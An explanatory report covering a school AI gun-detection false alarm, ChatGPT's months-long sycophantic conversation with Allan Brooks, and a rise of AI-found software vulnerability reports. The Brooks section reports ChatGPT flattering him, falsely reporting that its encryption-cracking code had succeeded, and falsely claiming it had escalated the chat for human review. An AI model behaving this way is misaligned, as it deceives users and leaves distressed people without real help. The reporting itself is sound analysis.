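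The system alerts so many people at once to save time. "Seconds matter," the district's head of school safety said when she announced it, according to WYPR's *Baltimore County schools roll out new gun detection system this week* (2023). The drawback is that a principal who reads about a possible gunman feels responsible for the students but has no assigned part in the decision, and few people in that position would find it easy to do nothing.

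### Nineteen minutes

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the images and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

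The resource officer had called the local precinct because it was after school hours. Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, recounts the police response as the students later described it in a lawsuit. At least six police cars pulled up where Allen and three friends were waiting for a ride home from football practice. Eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn. They ordered the boys to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapon.

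Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and reported in November 2025 that the software had reacted to more than the bag. Allen's hand was near his hip or pocket, and the item he was holding stuck out slightly beyond his fingers at an angle. This fits reporter Andrea Stevens's account that he balled up the empty bag and put it in his pocket. The camera may have caught him doing so.

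### How the principal missed the cancellation

The principal received the alert as a text message, opened the linked video, and paused it to zoom in. The inspector general found that someone using a phone to zoom in on the student's hand could miss the text message cancelling the alert. The principal also tried to contact the safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police, who said they had cleared the school grounds.

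Enlarging the picture was a sensible way to check the alert, but it also made it easier to miss that other people had already checked it.

The lawsuit alleges that the principal opened the alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation. If so, both messages were already on the phone, and a faster cancellation would have made no difference. In Hawaii, people waited for a correction that had not yet reached their phones, whereas the correction at Kenwood had arrived but was less noticeable than the alarm.

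The warning also lost information as people passed it on. The first officer responded to "a suspicious person with a weapon", a description that could easily have come from a witness. The description left out that the source was a computer's reading of a camera image, and that three trained people had rejected that reading. Something similar happened on the Vincennes, where a crewman's guess became an "F-14" label on the shared screens.

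Omnilert later said that everyone who received the alert also received notice of its cancellation. Even if that is true, the notice would not have reached the officers in the police cars, who learned of the threat through the precinct. The alert had gone to ten members of their own department, one of whom had helped to cancel it. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's broader finding that the district loses control over alerts once the police become involved.

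### Fewer than one alert in a hundred

The system had sent thousands of alerts to Baltimore County staff since 2023, and fewer than 1 percent required them to notify the police. Omnilert's monitoring had already filtered out 96 percent of the objects the software flagged. If the other 4 percent went to the district, fewer than one in 2,500 of the software's original detections required notifying the police (0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004).

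The students' lawsuit describes more than 99 percent of the alerts as false positives. Matthews points out that the inspector general did not quite find this, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A replica might also justify a call to the police, so some of the alerts that needed police may not have involved real guns.

Such a low share is unsurprising under the predictive-value formula, because visible guns are very rare in schools. When the district announced the system in November 2023, WYPR reported that three guns had turned up in county schools so far.

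Such a low share is tolerable while an alert only prompts a trained reviewer to look at a picture, which takes seconds. Sending armed officers is much more dangerous, because they could shoot a frightened student who runs or reaches into a pocket. The review therefore has to stop false alerts reliably before they reach the police.

The review also changes the odds that an alert is real. Suppose that one in 100 alerts involves a real gun, which is about the most these figures suggest, and that reviewers wrongly cancel one in 100 of those while cancelling almost all the harmless ones. Of 10,000 alerts, they would cancel one with a real gun and about 9,900 without, so a cancelled alert would have about a one in 10,000 chance of being real. The reviewers' error rate is invented, but the example shows how much the principal's judgement depended on one missing fact, that reviewers had cancelled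 the alert.

According to the lawsuit, the software put the probability of a gun at 90 percent. But fewer than one in 100 forwarded alerts needed police, so that figure is hard to accept as a true probability unless nearly all the other alerts scored far lower. Like the "highest" reliability rating on Petrov's screen, it probably measures how closely something resembles a threat, not the chance that the threat is real.

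Principals also see far fewer of these alerts than central reviewers do. If the district received 3,000 in two years, the reviewers would have seen about four a day, while the average principal among its 165 schools would have seen about 18 in all. The reviewers would soon learn how rarely an alert is serious. A principal would have much less chance to learn this, and might never have seen an alert as convincing as this one.

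These figures do not show how many guns the system misses. In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed a 16-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville, which also used Omnilert. An injured student sued the company in May 2026, alleging that the system failed to identify the handgun before the shooting began. No court has ruled on the claim, but the system can detect only some threats, so the absence of an alert does not prove that a school is safe.

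### What the inspector general recommended

The inspector general made three main recommendations:

- The safety office should review how many people receive alerts.
- Staff should use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.
- School executives and the county police should have training twice a year on the procedures.

The first two directly address the principal's mistake. Sending fewer alerts would mean fewer people could act on one outside the normal procedure, but also that fewer people could notice if the reviewers wrongly cleared a real gun. The app should help if it shows the cancellation with the picture, but a common format is not enough if enlarging the picture still covers the message.

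Training had been weak. The district told investigators it had trained administrators in person before activating the system, but it produced no attendance logs, and the investigators could not verify the claim. The district retrained all administrators in November 2025 and said it would adopt the recommendations. Retraining may help people remember whom to call, but it is less likely to help someone who doesn't know there is a cancellation to look for.

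In *Omnilert*, from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the students' lawyers address the police's part in the failure. They recommend that dispatch systems log cancellations automatically, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers, and that officers know when a call began with an AI alert. A dispatcher who checked the Kenwood alert at 7:17 would have found that it had been canceled 11 minutes earlier.

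### The dispute over racial bias

Allen and his three friends are Black, and people had complained to the inspector general that the software targeted students of colour. The report concluded that Omnilert "did not show any bias", on the grounds that the software considers moving objects and not a person's race or gender.

Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, disagrees. He told WMAR-2 News that he thinks a Black person walking a dog on school property would set off a false alert and a white woman would not. Civil rights groups, including the Randallstown NAACP, called the incident a case of systemic bias and asked for audits of the AI.

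The report's reasoning does not settle the matter, because software that never records race can still make more mistakes about some people than others, for example if a dark object is harder to distinguish from a dark hand in poor light. A description of the software's design cannot rule this out, though one false alert is not enough to show that it happened. Investigators could test for it by using the thousands of past alerts to compare how often the software wrongly flagged students of different skin colours, allowing for how often each group appeared on camera.

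Davis also asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities about white students. The question concerns human judgement, not the software's design. Investigators could examine it across many cases by checking which cancelled or doubtful alerts staff passed on to the police.

### The students, the officers and the principal

Allen recalled wondering whether he was going to die. In WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026), he said he was not used to having "all those guns" pointed at him. According to his grandfather, Allen was in therapy a month after the incident and avoided the benches where he had been sitting. He had also stopped waiting outside after practice. A lawyer for the four students said they all have flashbacks and nightmares and react when they see police. The lawyer is seeking damages for them, so this is weaker evidence than a clinical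 assessment, but such reactions would not be surprising.

The students were not operators, and they learned about the alert only after the police had searched them. Their distress came from what other people did in response to it. For an operator, that distress is one of the harms of acting on a false alarm.

The officers voiced doubts about the alert only after the search. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes several of them huddling over the picture and concluding it looked more like a bag than a weapon. According to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian article on the lawsuit, one officer told the students that "AI is not the best" and another muttered about "stupid AI cameras".

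By then the officers knew there was no gun, which would have made the bag easier to recognize. The safety officials made their decision before anyone had searched Allen, so it is better evidence that a careful look at the images was enough. Baltimore County Police said the officers had responded appropriately to the information they had at the time.

There is no public evidence of how the incident affected the wellbeing of the officers or the principal. The district offered counselling to staff as well as students, but that does not show that anyone needed or used it. The lawsuit alleges that the principal later texted colleagues "It was a bag of chips" with laughing emojis, which could express relief as easily as indifference. The officers' remarks do not show whether they would respond differently to the next alert.

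### Later false alarms and the 2026 lawsuit

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1250* refers to another false Omnilert alert, at Parkville High School in November 2025, which led staff to relocate students. OECD's *AI Weapon Detector Triggers False Lockdown at Florida School* records that the following month, an AI detector at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, mistook a clarinet for a gun and set off a Code Red lockdown.

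Allen and his friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. Omnilert apologized for the fear they felt but defended its design. It said that "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome" and that the quick cancellation showed the value of human review.

The district is standing by the technology, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026). The students say in their lawsuit that Kenwood still uses it, and they want a court to bar the district and the county from using Omnilert or similar systems until both have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff.

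## A chatbot that told its user encryption was broken

In May 2025, ChatGPT falsely told Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter in Cobourg, Ontario, that the two of them had discovered mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. It urged him to warn the authorities, and he did. Brooks was a private user and, unlike an operator, had no colleagues, procedures or second instrument to check the claim against. He doubted it from the first night and asked ChatGPT itself for a reality check more than 50 times.

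### From pi to a global emergency

DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, draws on the full transcript, in which Brooks wrote 90,000 words and the chatbot more than a million. It reports that the conversation took 300 hours over 21 days. Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, gives 19 days, which fits the dates of Brooks's first question (6 May) and the break (24 May). Over either period, 300 hours averages more than 14 hours a day, so the total may include time when the conversation was open while he did something else.

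Brooks had watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and asked ChatGPT to explain the number. When he remarked that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, saw this as the point where the replies changed from fairly accurate to flattering. Thirty-six messages after the first question about pi, ChatGPT told him he had "pierced the veil".

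This behaviour is called sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users and praise them too much. It arises partly because companies train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and people like praise. OpenAI had withdrawn an especially sycophantic update days before Brooks asked about pi.

The claims then grew:

| Date in May | What ChatGPT told Brooks |
|---|---|
| 6 | His ideas were not "even remotely crazy" |
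| 8 | Their theory was worth patenting and might apply to cryptography |
| 13 | He had "cracked 1024-bit keys" |
| 17 | At least one security agency was probably watching him |
| 18 | Their work was the first recorded framework for human-level AI |
| 24 | The theory had decoded a radio signal from deep space |

Brooks wanted proof, and ChatGPT appeared to supply it. It first wrote real programs to attack encryption, but when these made little progress, it reported success anyway. Brooks had not finished high school and had no training in computer science. He ran code he did not understand on an old laptop that took hours to finish, which must have felt like a real experiment. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom the reporters consulted, found no merit in the formulas or the programs, and said that a chatbot asked for code to verify something will often "just cheat".

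The demonstration added no evidence, because ChatGPT had made the claim, designed the test and announced the result. Any error in the claim could also have affected the test.

Once the encryption seemed broken, Brooks thought he had to prevent a disaster. ChatGPT drafted warnings, which he sent to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and others, and it advised him to call himself an independent security researcher on LinkedIn. Almost nobody answered. ChatGPT attributed the silence to the seriousness of the findings, but more likely the recipients saw no merit in them. Under ChatGPT's explanation, either a reply or silence would support the theory, so Brooks could no longer test it by writing to people.

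ChatGPT also cited his doubts as evidence that he was not deluded. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in his lawsuit, reproduces an exchange from 19 May, after his brother had suggested that he was manic. The reasons ChatGPT listed included that he had questioned himself constantly and asked for expert review.

### Fifty answers from one source

The students in Skitka's flight experiment often failed to look at the gauges that contradicted their computer. Brooks looked for contrary evidence, but he asked the same chatbot whose claims he was trying to check.

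Fifty reassurances would be strong evidence if each were a separate judgement. Suppose that one in a million such claims is true, and that an independent expert is twice as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one. Each expert's endorsement would double the odds that the claim is true, so twenty would multiply them by about a million and bring them to about even. But if a single source endorses the claim whether or not it is true, the odds stay at one in a million even after fifty endorsements.

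The record suggests that the chatbot's answers were not independent judgements. If each answer had an independent one in ten chance of being sceptical, the chance of the chatbot reassuring Brooks 50 times in a row would have been about 0.5 percent (0.9^50).

The answers depended on each other because a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far. Toner compares it to an improvising actor who adds to a scene, and by then the scene was about a historic discovery. Starting a new chat in ChatGPT might not have helped much, because a recent memory feature, on by default, carried material over from earlier chats. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a study that modelled how people and chatbots strengthen each other's false beliefs, found that a chatbot's consistency with its own earlier statements can spread and amplify its errors, which then reinforce the user's belief through later replies.

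Unlike Brooks, who was isolated, an operator has other instruments and colleagues, but Brooks's method would still have the same problem. An analyst who questions an AI system about its own alarm, in the same session that produced it, may get a longer and more confident explanation but no new evidence. The questions are still useful if they produce something the analyst can check elsewhere, such as a file, a measurement or a step in a proof.

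### How a second chatbot helped

Brooks asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, about the theory twice. According to Milton, Gemini's first answer was that Brooks would be a modern Einstein if the theory worked. The answer was conditional, but Brooks took it as encouragement.

On 24 May, having realized that his earlier questions had been leading, he opened a new chat with Gemini and asked how likely it was that such a discovery was wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". For about half an hour he relayed each chatbot's arguments to the other, until ChatGPT conceded that the discovery was false.

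To test whether Gemini was simply the better model, the Times reporters gave excerpts of the conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and had each write the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, whichever part of the conversation they were given. The test was small, with fewer than 20 messages of context each time, but it suggests that the new conversation and the neutral question mattered more than the change of company.

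| Check | What it shared with the original claim |
|---|---|
| Asking ChatGPT again | The model, the conversation and the stored memories |
| Showing friends screenshots | ChatGPT's description of the discovery |
| Asking Gemini a leading question | The assumption that the theory might work |
| Asking Gemini neutrally in a new chat | Brooks's description, but not the weeks of praise |
| Solving a puzzle set by a cryptographer | Nothing |

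Brooks's friends were enthusiastic, and one came to share the belief, but they had little to judge by except what ChatGPT had written. Gemini's assessment was much more independent, though it relied mainly on how implausible the claim was and did not test the mathematics either. That assessment was sound in this case, but implausibility can't settle every such claim, since AI models found real weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography in 2026.

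The last row of the table describes the best check, because a claim to have broken encryption is unusually easy to test. Someone else encrypts a message, keeps the key, and sees whether the claimant can read it. The one expert who replied to Brooks offered something like this. Milton writes that the expert sent Brooks puzzles to crack and then stopped responding, while DT Next reports that a mathematician at an American federal agency asked for proof. A person who can't follow the reasoning behind an alarming technical verdict may still be able to ask for a result that someone else can verify.

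### Adler's analysis

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later studied the chats in full. He ran OpenAI's safety classifiers, programs that label text for particular behaviours, on one conversation with more than 200 messages from ChatGPT. The classifiers flagged 83 percent of the messages for over-validating Brooks, 86 percent for unwavering agreement, and 91 percent for affirming that he was unique.

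These rates come from a single conversation, and Adler noted that they varied between conversations. Without rates from ordinary chats for comparison, they also don't show how well the classifiers would distinguish a user in trouble from one getting friendly help with a recipe. But they support his main criticism. In *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, Nolan (2025) quotes him as telling Fortune that OpenAI had tools that could detect the problem but had not connected them to the rest of its safety system.

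Adler also found that ChatGPT had made false claims about reporting the conversation. After his belief collapsed, Brooks asked ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now", and later that the session was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". ChatGPT could not do either. Adler knew this from his four years working at OpenAI, yet ChatGPT made the claims so insistently that he wondered whether the company had added the feature. OpenAI confirmed to him that it had not.

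Adler settled the question because he could ask someone other than the chatbot. A false assurance that help is coming is dangerous because a distressed user who believes it may stop looking for help. Brooks kept looking and wrote to OpenAI's support staff himself, but according to Nolan their replies were largely generic, with advice on personalization settings. One agent eventually acknowledged a "critical failure in the safeguards".

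ChatGPT's apology to Brooks deserves similar caution. His lawyers argue that its detailed list of the harm he suffered indicates that the product and OpenAI were aware of his situation. But Brooks had described his missed meals and calls to security agencies in the chat, and ChatGPT generated the apology by the same process as the praise. When his story became one of being deceived by a machine, ChatGPT continued it. The apology was right about the mathematics, but it is poor evidence of what anyone at the company knew.

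### The aftermath for Brooks

While he believed the alarm, Brooks felt what he called "the weight of HUMANITY on my shoulders". He ate and slept little, did his job badly, and looked for agents through the curtains and at his son's school.

Learning that the alarm was false brought Brooks little relief. People in Hawaii were glad to learn that no missile was coming, but the belief Brooks lost had also led him to see himself as a genius and a rescuer, even as it frightened him. He called the realization "totally devastating" and told ChatGPT that the experience had made his mental health "2000x worse". After he sued, he described extreme anxiety, paranoia and trouble sleeping and eating to CTV News. He said that he was on disability leave and that the episode had ruined his career.

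He is a plaintiff with a reason to emphasize the harm, but the transcript recorded his distress before he had a lawyer. The effect on his work was more mixed. He kept his job through the episode, then resigned at the end of 2025 to take a paid job with the Human Line, a support and advocacy group for people with similar experiences.

### The lawsuit and OpenAI's reply

Brooks sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Los Angeles in November 2025. Six other plaintiffs brought similar cases at the same time. Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* lists his claims, which include defective design, failure to warn of the risks, and unfair competition.

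On 3 February 2026, a judge granted a petition to coordinate the user's case with 11 others and paused them all until a trial judge was in place. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported coordination and two other plaintiffs opposed it. The group has since grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Separately, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026. In their suits, they accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims and list encouraging delusions among the harms, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

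OpenAI called Brooks's experience "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said that it trains ChatGPT to recognize distress, calm conversations down and guide people towards real-world support. It told Fortune that the chats involved an earlier version. As of March 2026 it had not filed a defence, so its legal response to the claim that ChatGPT's design caused the harm was not yet known.

### Did ChatGPT cause the belief or feed an illness?

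People often call such episodes "AI psychosis". The National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* points out that the term is not a clinical diagnosis and covers both people who develop delusions during heavy chatbot use and people whose existing delusions deepen. Much of the disagreement is about which of these is happening.

Two clinicians disagreed about Brooks's mental state. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features", including lost sleep and grandiose ideas. She thought his cannabis use was significant, because cannabis can cause psychosis. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without psychological problems. His therapist thought he was neither psychotic nor clinically delusional. Vasan worked from the transcript, while the therapist first saw him in July, after the belief had gone.

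There is a good case that ChatGPT caused the belief. Brooks had no history of mental illness and had used the chatbot for about two years without trouble. The claims of a breakthrough, danger and surveillance all came from ChatGPT first. He also gave up the belief within about an hour of hearing good arguments against it, whereas clinical delusions typically persist despite contrary evidence. His experience was more like being misled by a trusted adviser than being ill.

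The opposing argument is that hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT and few had this experience, so something about the person must matter too. A person with no diagnosis can still be vulnerable, and heavy cannabis use and lost sleep could each have made Brooks more vulnerable. In other cases the illness plainly came first. Milton describes Tom Millar, who already had post-traumatic stress disorder when ChatGPT praised him as a visionary physicist. Nolan describes Alex Taylor, who had bipolar and schizoaffective disorders. ChatGPT's first replies appeared to encourage his delusions and anger before its safeguards took effect. Police shot him dead when he reportedly charged at them with a knife.

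Both accounts can be true of the same person. *The Dynamics of Delusion* notes that mildly delusional beliefs are common, and that clinical delusions differ mainly in how preoccupying, firmly held and distressing they are. A chatbot could turn a harmless odd idea into a clinical delusion by discussing it for hours every day. Vasan described ChatGPT as an "accelerant", which allows that the problem may have begun before the chatbot was involved.

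University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* compares these cases to delusions that one person passes to another, which often end only when the second person gets away from the first. Brooks gave up the belief after he turned to another source, though he had not stopped talking to ChatGPT.

The evidence supports the claim that ChatGPT gave a man with no known illness a false belief and sustained it, but it does not establish that a chatbot can cause psychosis in someone with no vulnerability to it.

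### Cases and company figures

Most of the published cases come from journalism. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) describes a paper by the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues, who examined 17 cases in news articles from April to June 2025. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues also review cases from the press, including Brooks's. These collections show that the pattern exists and what it looks like, but not how common it is, because reporters choose striking stories. They also rarely include the medical records that would reveal an earlier illness.

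Brooks's complaint cites a much larger number, OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that about 0.07 percent of weekly users, or some 560,000 of 800 million, show signs of mania, psychosis or acute suicidal thinking. This figure does not measure harm from ChatGPT, since some people in any group that large will be ill in a given week, whatever software they use. And if OpenAI's method wrongly flagged just one user in 2,000, those errors would account for 400,000 of the 560,000. An article from Santa Clara University also quotes Adler's caution that companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

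A stronger study would collect new users' medical histories, follow them for a year, and compare heavy users with similar people who used chatbots little. Researchers would still have to rule out that people talk to a chatbot all night because they are becoming manic. The order of events matters in the same way when studying burnout among nurses.

### Have newer models improved?

In August 2025, OpenAI announced reminders to take breaks during long sessions and better detection of distress. The same week, it released GPT-5, which was partly meant to be less sycophantic. OpenAI says later changes, made with more than 170 mental health experts, cut improper responses to users in distress by 65 to 80 percent. Anthropic said it was working to have Claude assess users' theories critically and express concern at grandiose ideas.

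Outside tests suggest that some models have improved. Milton cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4o, the model Brooks used, responded properly to statements such as "I'm actually dead" only 45 percent of the time. In a later test, researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London simulated a user with symptoms of psychosis. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, the newer ChatGPT model and Claude tried to slow the user down, while Gemini and xAI's Grok encouraged the delusions. Gemini's poor result is another reason to think Brooks benefited more from a fresh conversation than from a safer model.

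These tests measure what chatbots write, not what happens to people. *DelusionEval* (2026), which reviews earlier tests, notes that none of them used conversations with real users. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) gave 15 models the same 30 scripted messages from a user sliding into psychosis. This makes the comparison fair, but the scripted user gets worse whatever the model replies, so the test cannot show whether a good reply would have helped. *AI Psychosis* (2026) used simulated users based on people's Reddit posts. They respond to the chatbot, but only as software predicts those people would.

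OpenAI's percentage also doesn't show how bad answers can cluster in one long conversation. Brooks got 50 bad answers because one conversation had gone wrong, so a model could give far fewer bad answers on average and still fail repeatedly once it had started going along with a user's story. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in longer chats. The most relevant test would start a new model in the middle of a conversation like Brooks's, as the Times reporters did, and count how often it stops going along with the story.

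Brooks's lawsuit also asks that ChatGPT automatically notify a user's emergency contacts of suicidal thoughts or delusional beliefs. If 0.07 percent of users were in such a crisis, and the software caught 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else, only about 6 percent of its warnings would be correct. Trained reviewers could remove many of the false warnings before they reached a relative, but they would have to read users' very private conversations to do it.

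## Security teams facing machine-found flaws in 2026

In 2026, AI systems reported large numbers of flaws in widely used software, and many of them were real. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had also found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. ChatGPT had falsely told Allan Brooks something similar in 2025. People who dismiss such reports may now leave a real danger in place, but they often receive more reports than they can check.

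Security analysts and software maintainers do most of this checking. Analysts watch an organization's computers for attacks, using software that alerts them to suspicious events such as an unusual login, and they have to decide whether an attack is under way. Maintainers look after a piece of software and repair it when someone reports a flaw. They have to decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability, meaning that an attacker could exploit it, or an ordinary bug, which can usually wait.

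### From invented flaws to real ones

The software curl transfers data over the internet and has perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. The curl project has published unusually detailed figures on the vulnerability reports it receives. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, writes that curl began paying for reports in 2019 and used to confirm more than 15 percent of them. In 2025 that share fell below 5 percent as people sent in worthless reports written by AI. In slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he examines one that described a nonexistent function and a crash that never happened.

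At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports to remove the incentive to invent them. The number of reports dropped for a few weeks and then rose again, but the new ones were much better, as Stenberg explained in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

| Period | Number of reports compared with 2025 | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Less than half | About 15% |
| 2025 | Same | Less than 5% |
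| March and April 2026 | About twice | 15–16% |

The team received twice as many reports each month as in 2025, and the share confirmed was at least three times as high, so the team had at least six times as many vulnerabilities to repair.

Even so, a maintainer who dismissed every report in the spring of 2026 would have been right about 85 percent of the time, the same as in 2024. The reports' predictive value, about 15 percent, was only slightly better than the 12 percent that Wong and colleagues found for Epic's sepsis alerts. But dismissal had become riskier, because there were far more reports, so dismissing them all would have missed many more vulnerabilities, and because many of the reports that did not describe a vulnerability now described a real bug.

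False reports also became harder to recognize. In 2025, an overly polite tone or an impossible claim often gave them away. By October 2026, AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of vulnerability reports curl had received in recent months, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026), and most were accurate. Polish and detail therefore did little to help maintainers judge whether a report was true.

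The number of reports still varies widely. In his weekly notes, Stenberg mentioned about ten new reports a day on 24 October 2026 and counted eight for the whole week on 21 November. None of the eight was a vulnerability, but this does not show that quality has fallen again. At a 15 percent confirmation rate, a set of eight reports would contain no vulnerability about 27 percent of the time (0.85^8).

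In a comment reproduced by Willison (2026), Linux maintainer Willy Tarreau said that the security list for Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. That later rose to about ten a week, with AI slop making up the increase. By early 2026 the list received five to ten reports a day, most of them correct, and the security team had to bring in more maintainers.

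Liu, Lyu and colleagues looked for the pattern more widely in *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026). They examined 120,918 bug reports that 101 open-source projects had received from the start of 2024 to September 2026. Among the AI-involved reports on which maintainers reached a decision, the share judged valid rose by an average of 4.89 percentage points per quarter. Only 8.3 percent of all reports in the last quarter involved AI, far below Stenberg's figure. But most of these reports were about ordinary bugs, and the researchers could identify AI involvement only if someone in the discussion mentioned or suspected it.

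### Forty-five claims in one email

Early on 5 November 2026, curl's maintainers received an automated email reporting 45 security vulnerabilities. It came from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source code for flaws and that curl had asked to join. The email listed one flaw as medium severity and the other 44 as low.

The maintainers assessed all 45, and Stenberg published the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). Five were low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The last described curl's correct code as a flaw and proposed a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

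About 91 percent of the scanner's reports identified a real problem in the code, but only 11 percent identified a vulnerability. Operators need to know whether a system's accuracy figure counts all real problems or only vulnerabilities. The 11 percent figure is low partly because curl had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability.

The correct findings still created work for the team. Two weeks after the email, it had not yet dealt with eleven of the bugs, and Stenberg was considering leaving the programme if its findings remained so trivial.

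### A quick check and a slow one

The quickest way to test a report is to run its reproducer, a short program or list of steps that is supposed to trigger the flaw. If the software crashes as described, the flaw exists, even if the AI that found it is unreliable. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the odds that a report was valid were 2.25 times as high when AI helped reproduce the problem. Using AI to write the report made no such difference.

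A maintainer has to run the reproducer, not just check that the report includes one. Maintainers rejected 23.5 percent of AI-generated reproducers, compared with 5.1 percent of the others.

Running a reproducer does not show whether an attacker could use the flaw. AI systems often find strange combinations of settings that make curl misbehave but that no real application would use. According to Stenberg's slides, working out whether such a flaw matters takes hours or days, and good reports take longer to assess than bad ones. A maintainer can reject a report about an invented function as soon as a search fails to find the function, but must fully analyze a real flaw.

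Different people now often report the same flaw, which Tarreau said had never happened before. Their agreement is weak evidence that the flaw is real, because they may have used similar tools that make the same mistakes. But if the flaw is real, duplicate reports are a reason to fix it sooner, since attackers with the same tools could find it too.

People who report flaws can take over some of the checking. Liu and colleagues submitted 53 reports of AI-found flaws after verifying the claims and confirming that the flaws were reproducible. Maintainers accepted 37, rejected two and had not reached a clear verdict on the other 14. The acceptance rate was 70 percent, compared with 25.5 percent in the researchers' main dataset, which suggests that this care helps. However, researchers who are testing their own advice probably choose strong cases.

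### Maintainers under strain

Curl's maintainers remained under pressure even as the reports they received became more accurate. Stenberg wrote that the worthless reports of 2025 took "a serious mental toll" and wasted the team's time. In *The pressure* (May 2026), he described the valid ones as an even greater burden. He had usually worked about 50 hours a week and was now working more, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), he wrote that by October all the key maintainers felt strained and overloaded.

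Alarm fatigue does not fully describe this strain, because it comes from alarms that need no action. Stenberg said the team could ignore the reports but felt responsible for software that so many people use. Removing false alarms reduces hospital nurses' work, but a true report gives a maintainer more work than a false one.

This is mainly one man's account. Stenberg also sells support for curl and asks companies to fund it, so he has a reason to emphasize the workload. But the project took steps that it would hardly have taken if the pressure had been slight:

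- It refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that its maintainers could rest, although customers with support contracts still got help. Stenberg announced the break in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) and wrote that the team would read about any emergency in August.
- From 26 October, it asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where volunteers could help to assess and repair them.

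Both steps carry some risk. The July break resembles a nurse switching off a monitor, except that curl announced it in advance and had not published a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023. A serious flaw was therefore unlikely to turn up in any one month, but attackers remained active during the break. Reporting minor flaws publicly gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them before users install the repair. By late November, Stenberg reported that more volunteers were contributing, though he was spending more of his own time reviewing their work.

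Researchers have hardly measured burnout among maintainers. *BurnRiSc* (2026), a proposal for detecting it from public project records, explains that maintainers are exposed to burnout because users can make unlimited demands without giving anything up, and no manager can move the work to someone else. Existing measures depend on surveys and interviews, so researchers still cannot say whether the risk of burnout rises after someone finds a vulnerability. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026), which draws on blog posts, forum comments and mailing lists, reports that floods of AI-generated contributions exhaust maintainers and drive some to withdraw, but it does not measure how often this happens.

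### Burnout among analysts

Independent evidence about analysts is also limited, because secrecy rules and non-disclosure agreements keep most researchers out of analysts' workplaces. Many surveys of alert volume come from companies that sell security products, and these companies have an interest in showing that analysts are overwhelmed.

Mehjabin, Kim and colleagues avoided the problem of secrecy by studying what security staff write online. Their paper, *Cyber Exodus* (2026), analyses 354,861 posts from five Reddit communities between January 2018 and April 2026. They used AI to look for the four symptoms in the Burnout Assessment Tool, an established questionnaire: exhaustion, trouble controlling emotions, trouble thinking clearly, and mental distance (becoming indifferent or cynical about the work).

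At least one symptom appeared in 12,237 posts, or 3.4 percent. The figure doesn't measure how common burnout is among analysts, because the researchers counted posts rather than people, and about three-quarters of the posts came from a community for system administrators, only some of whom do security work.

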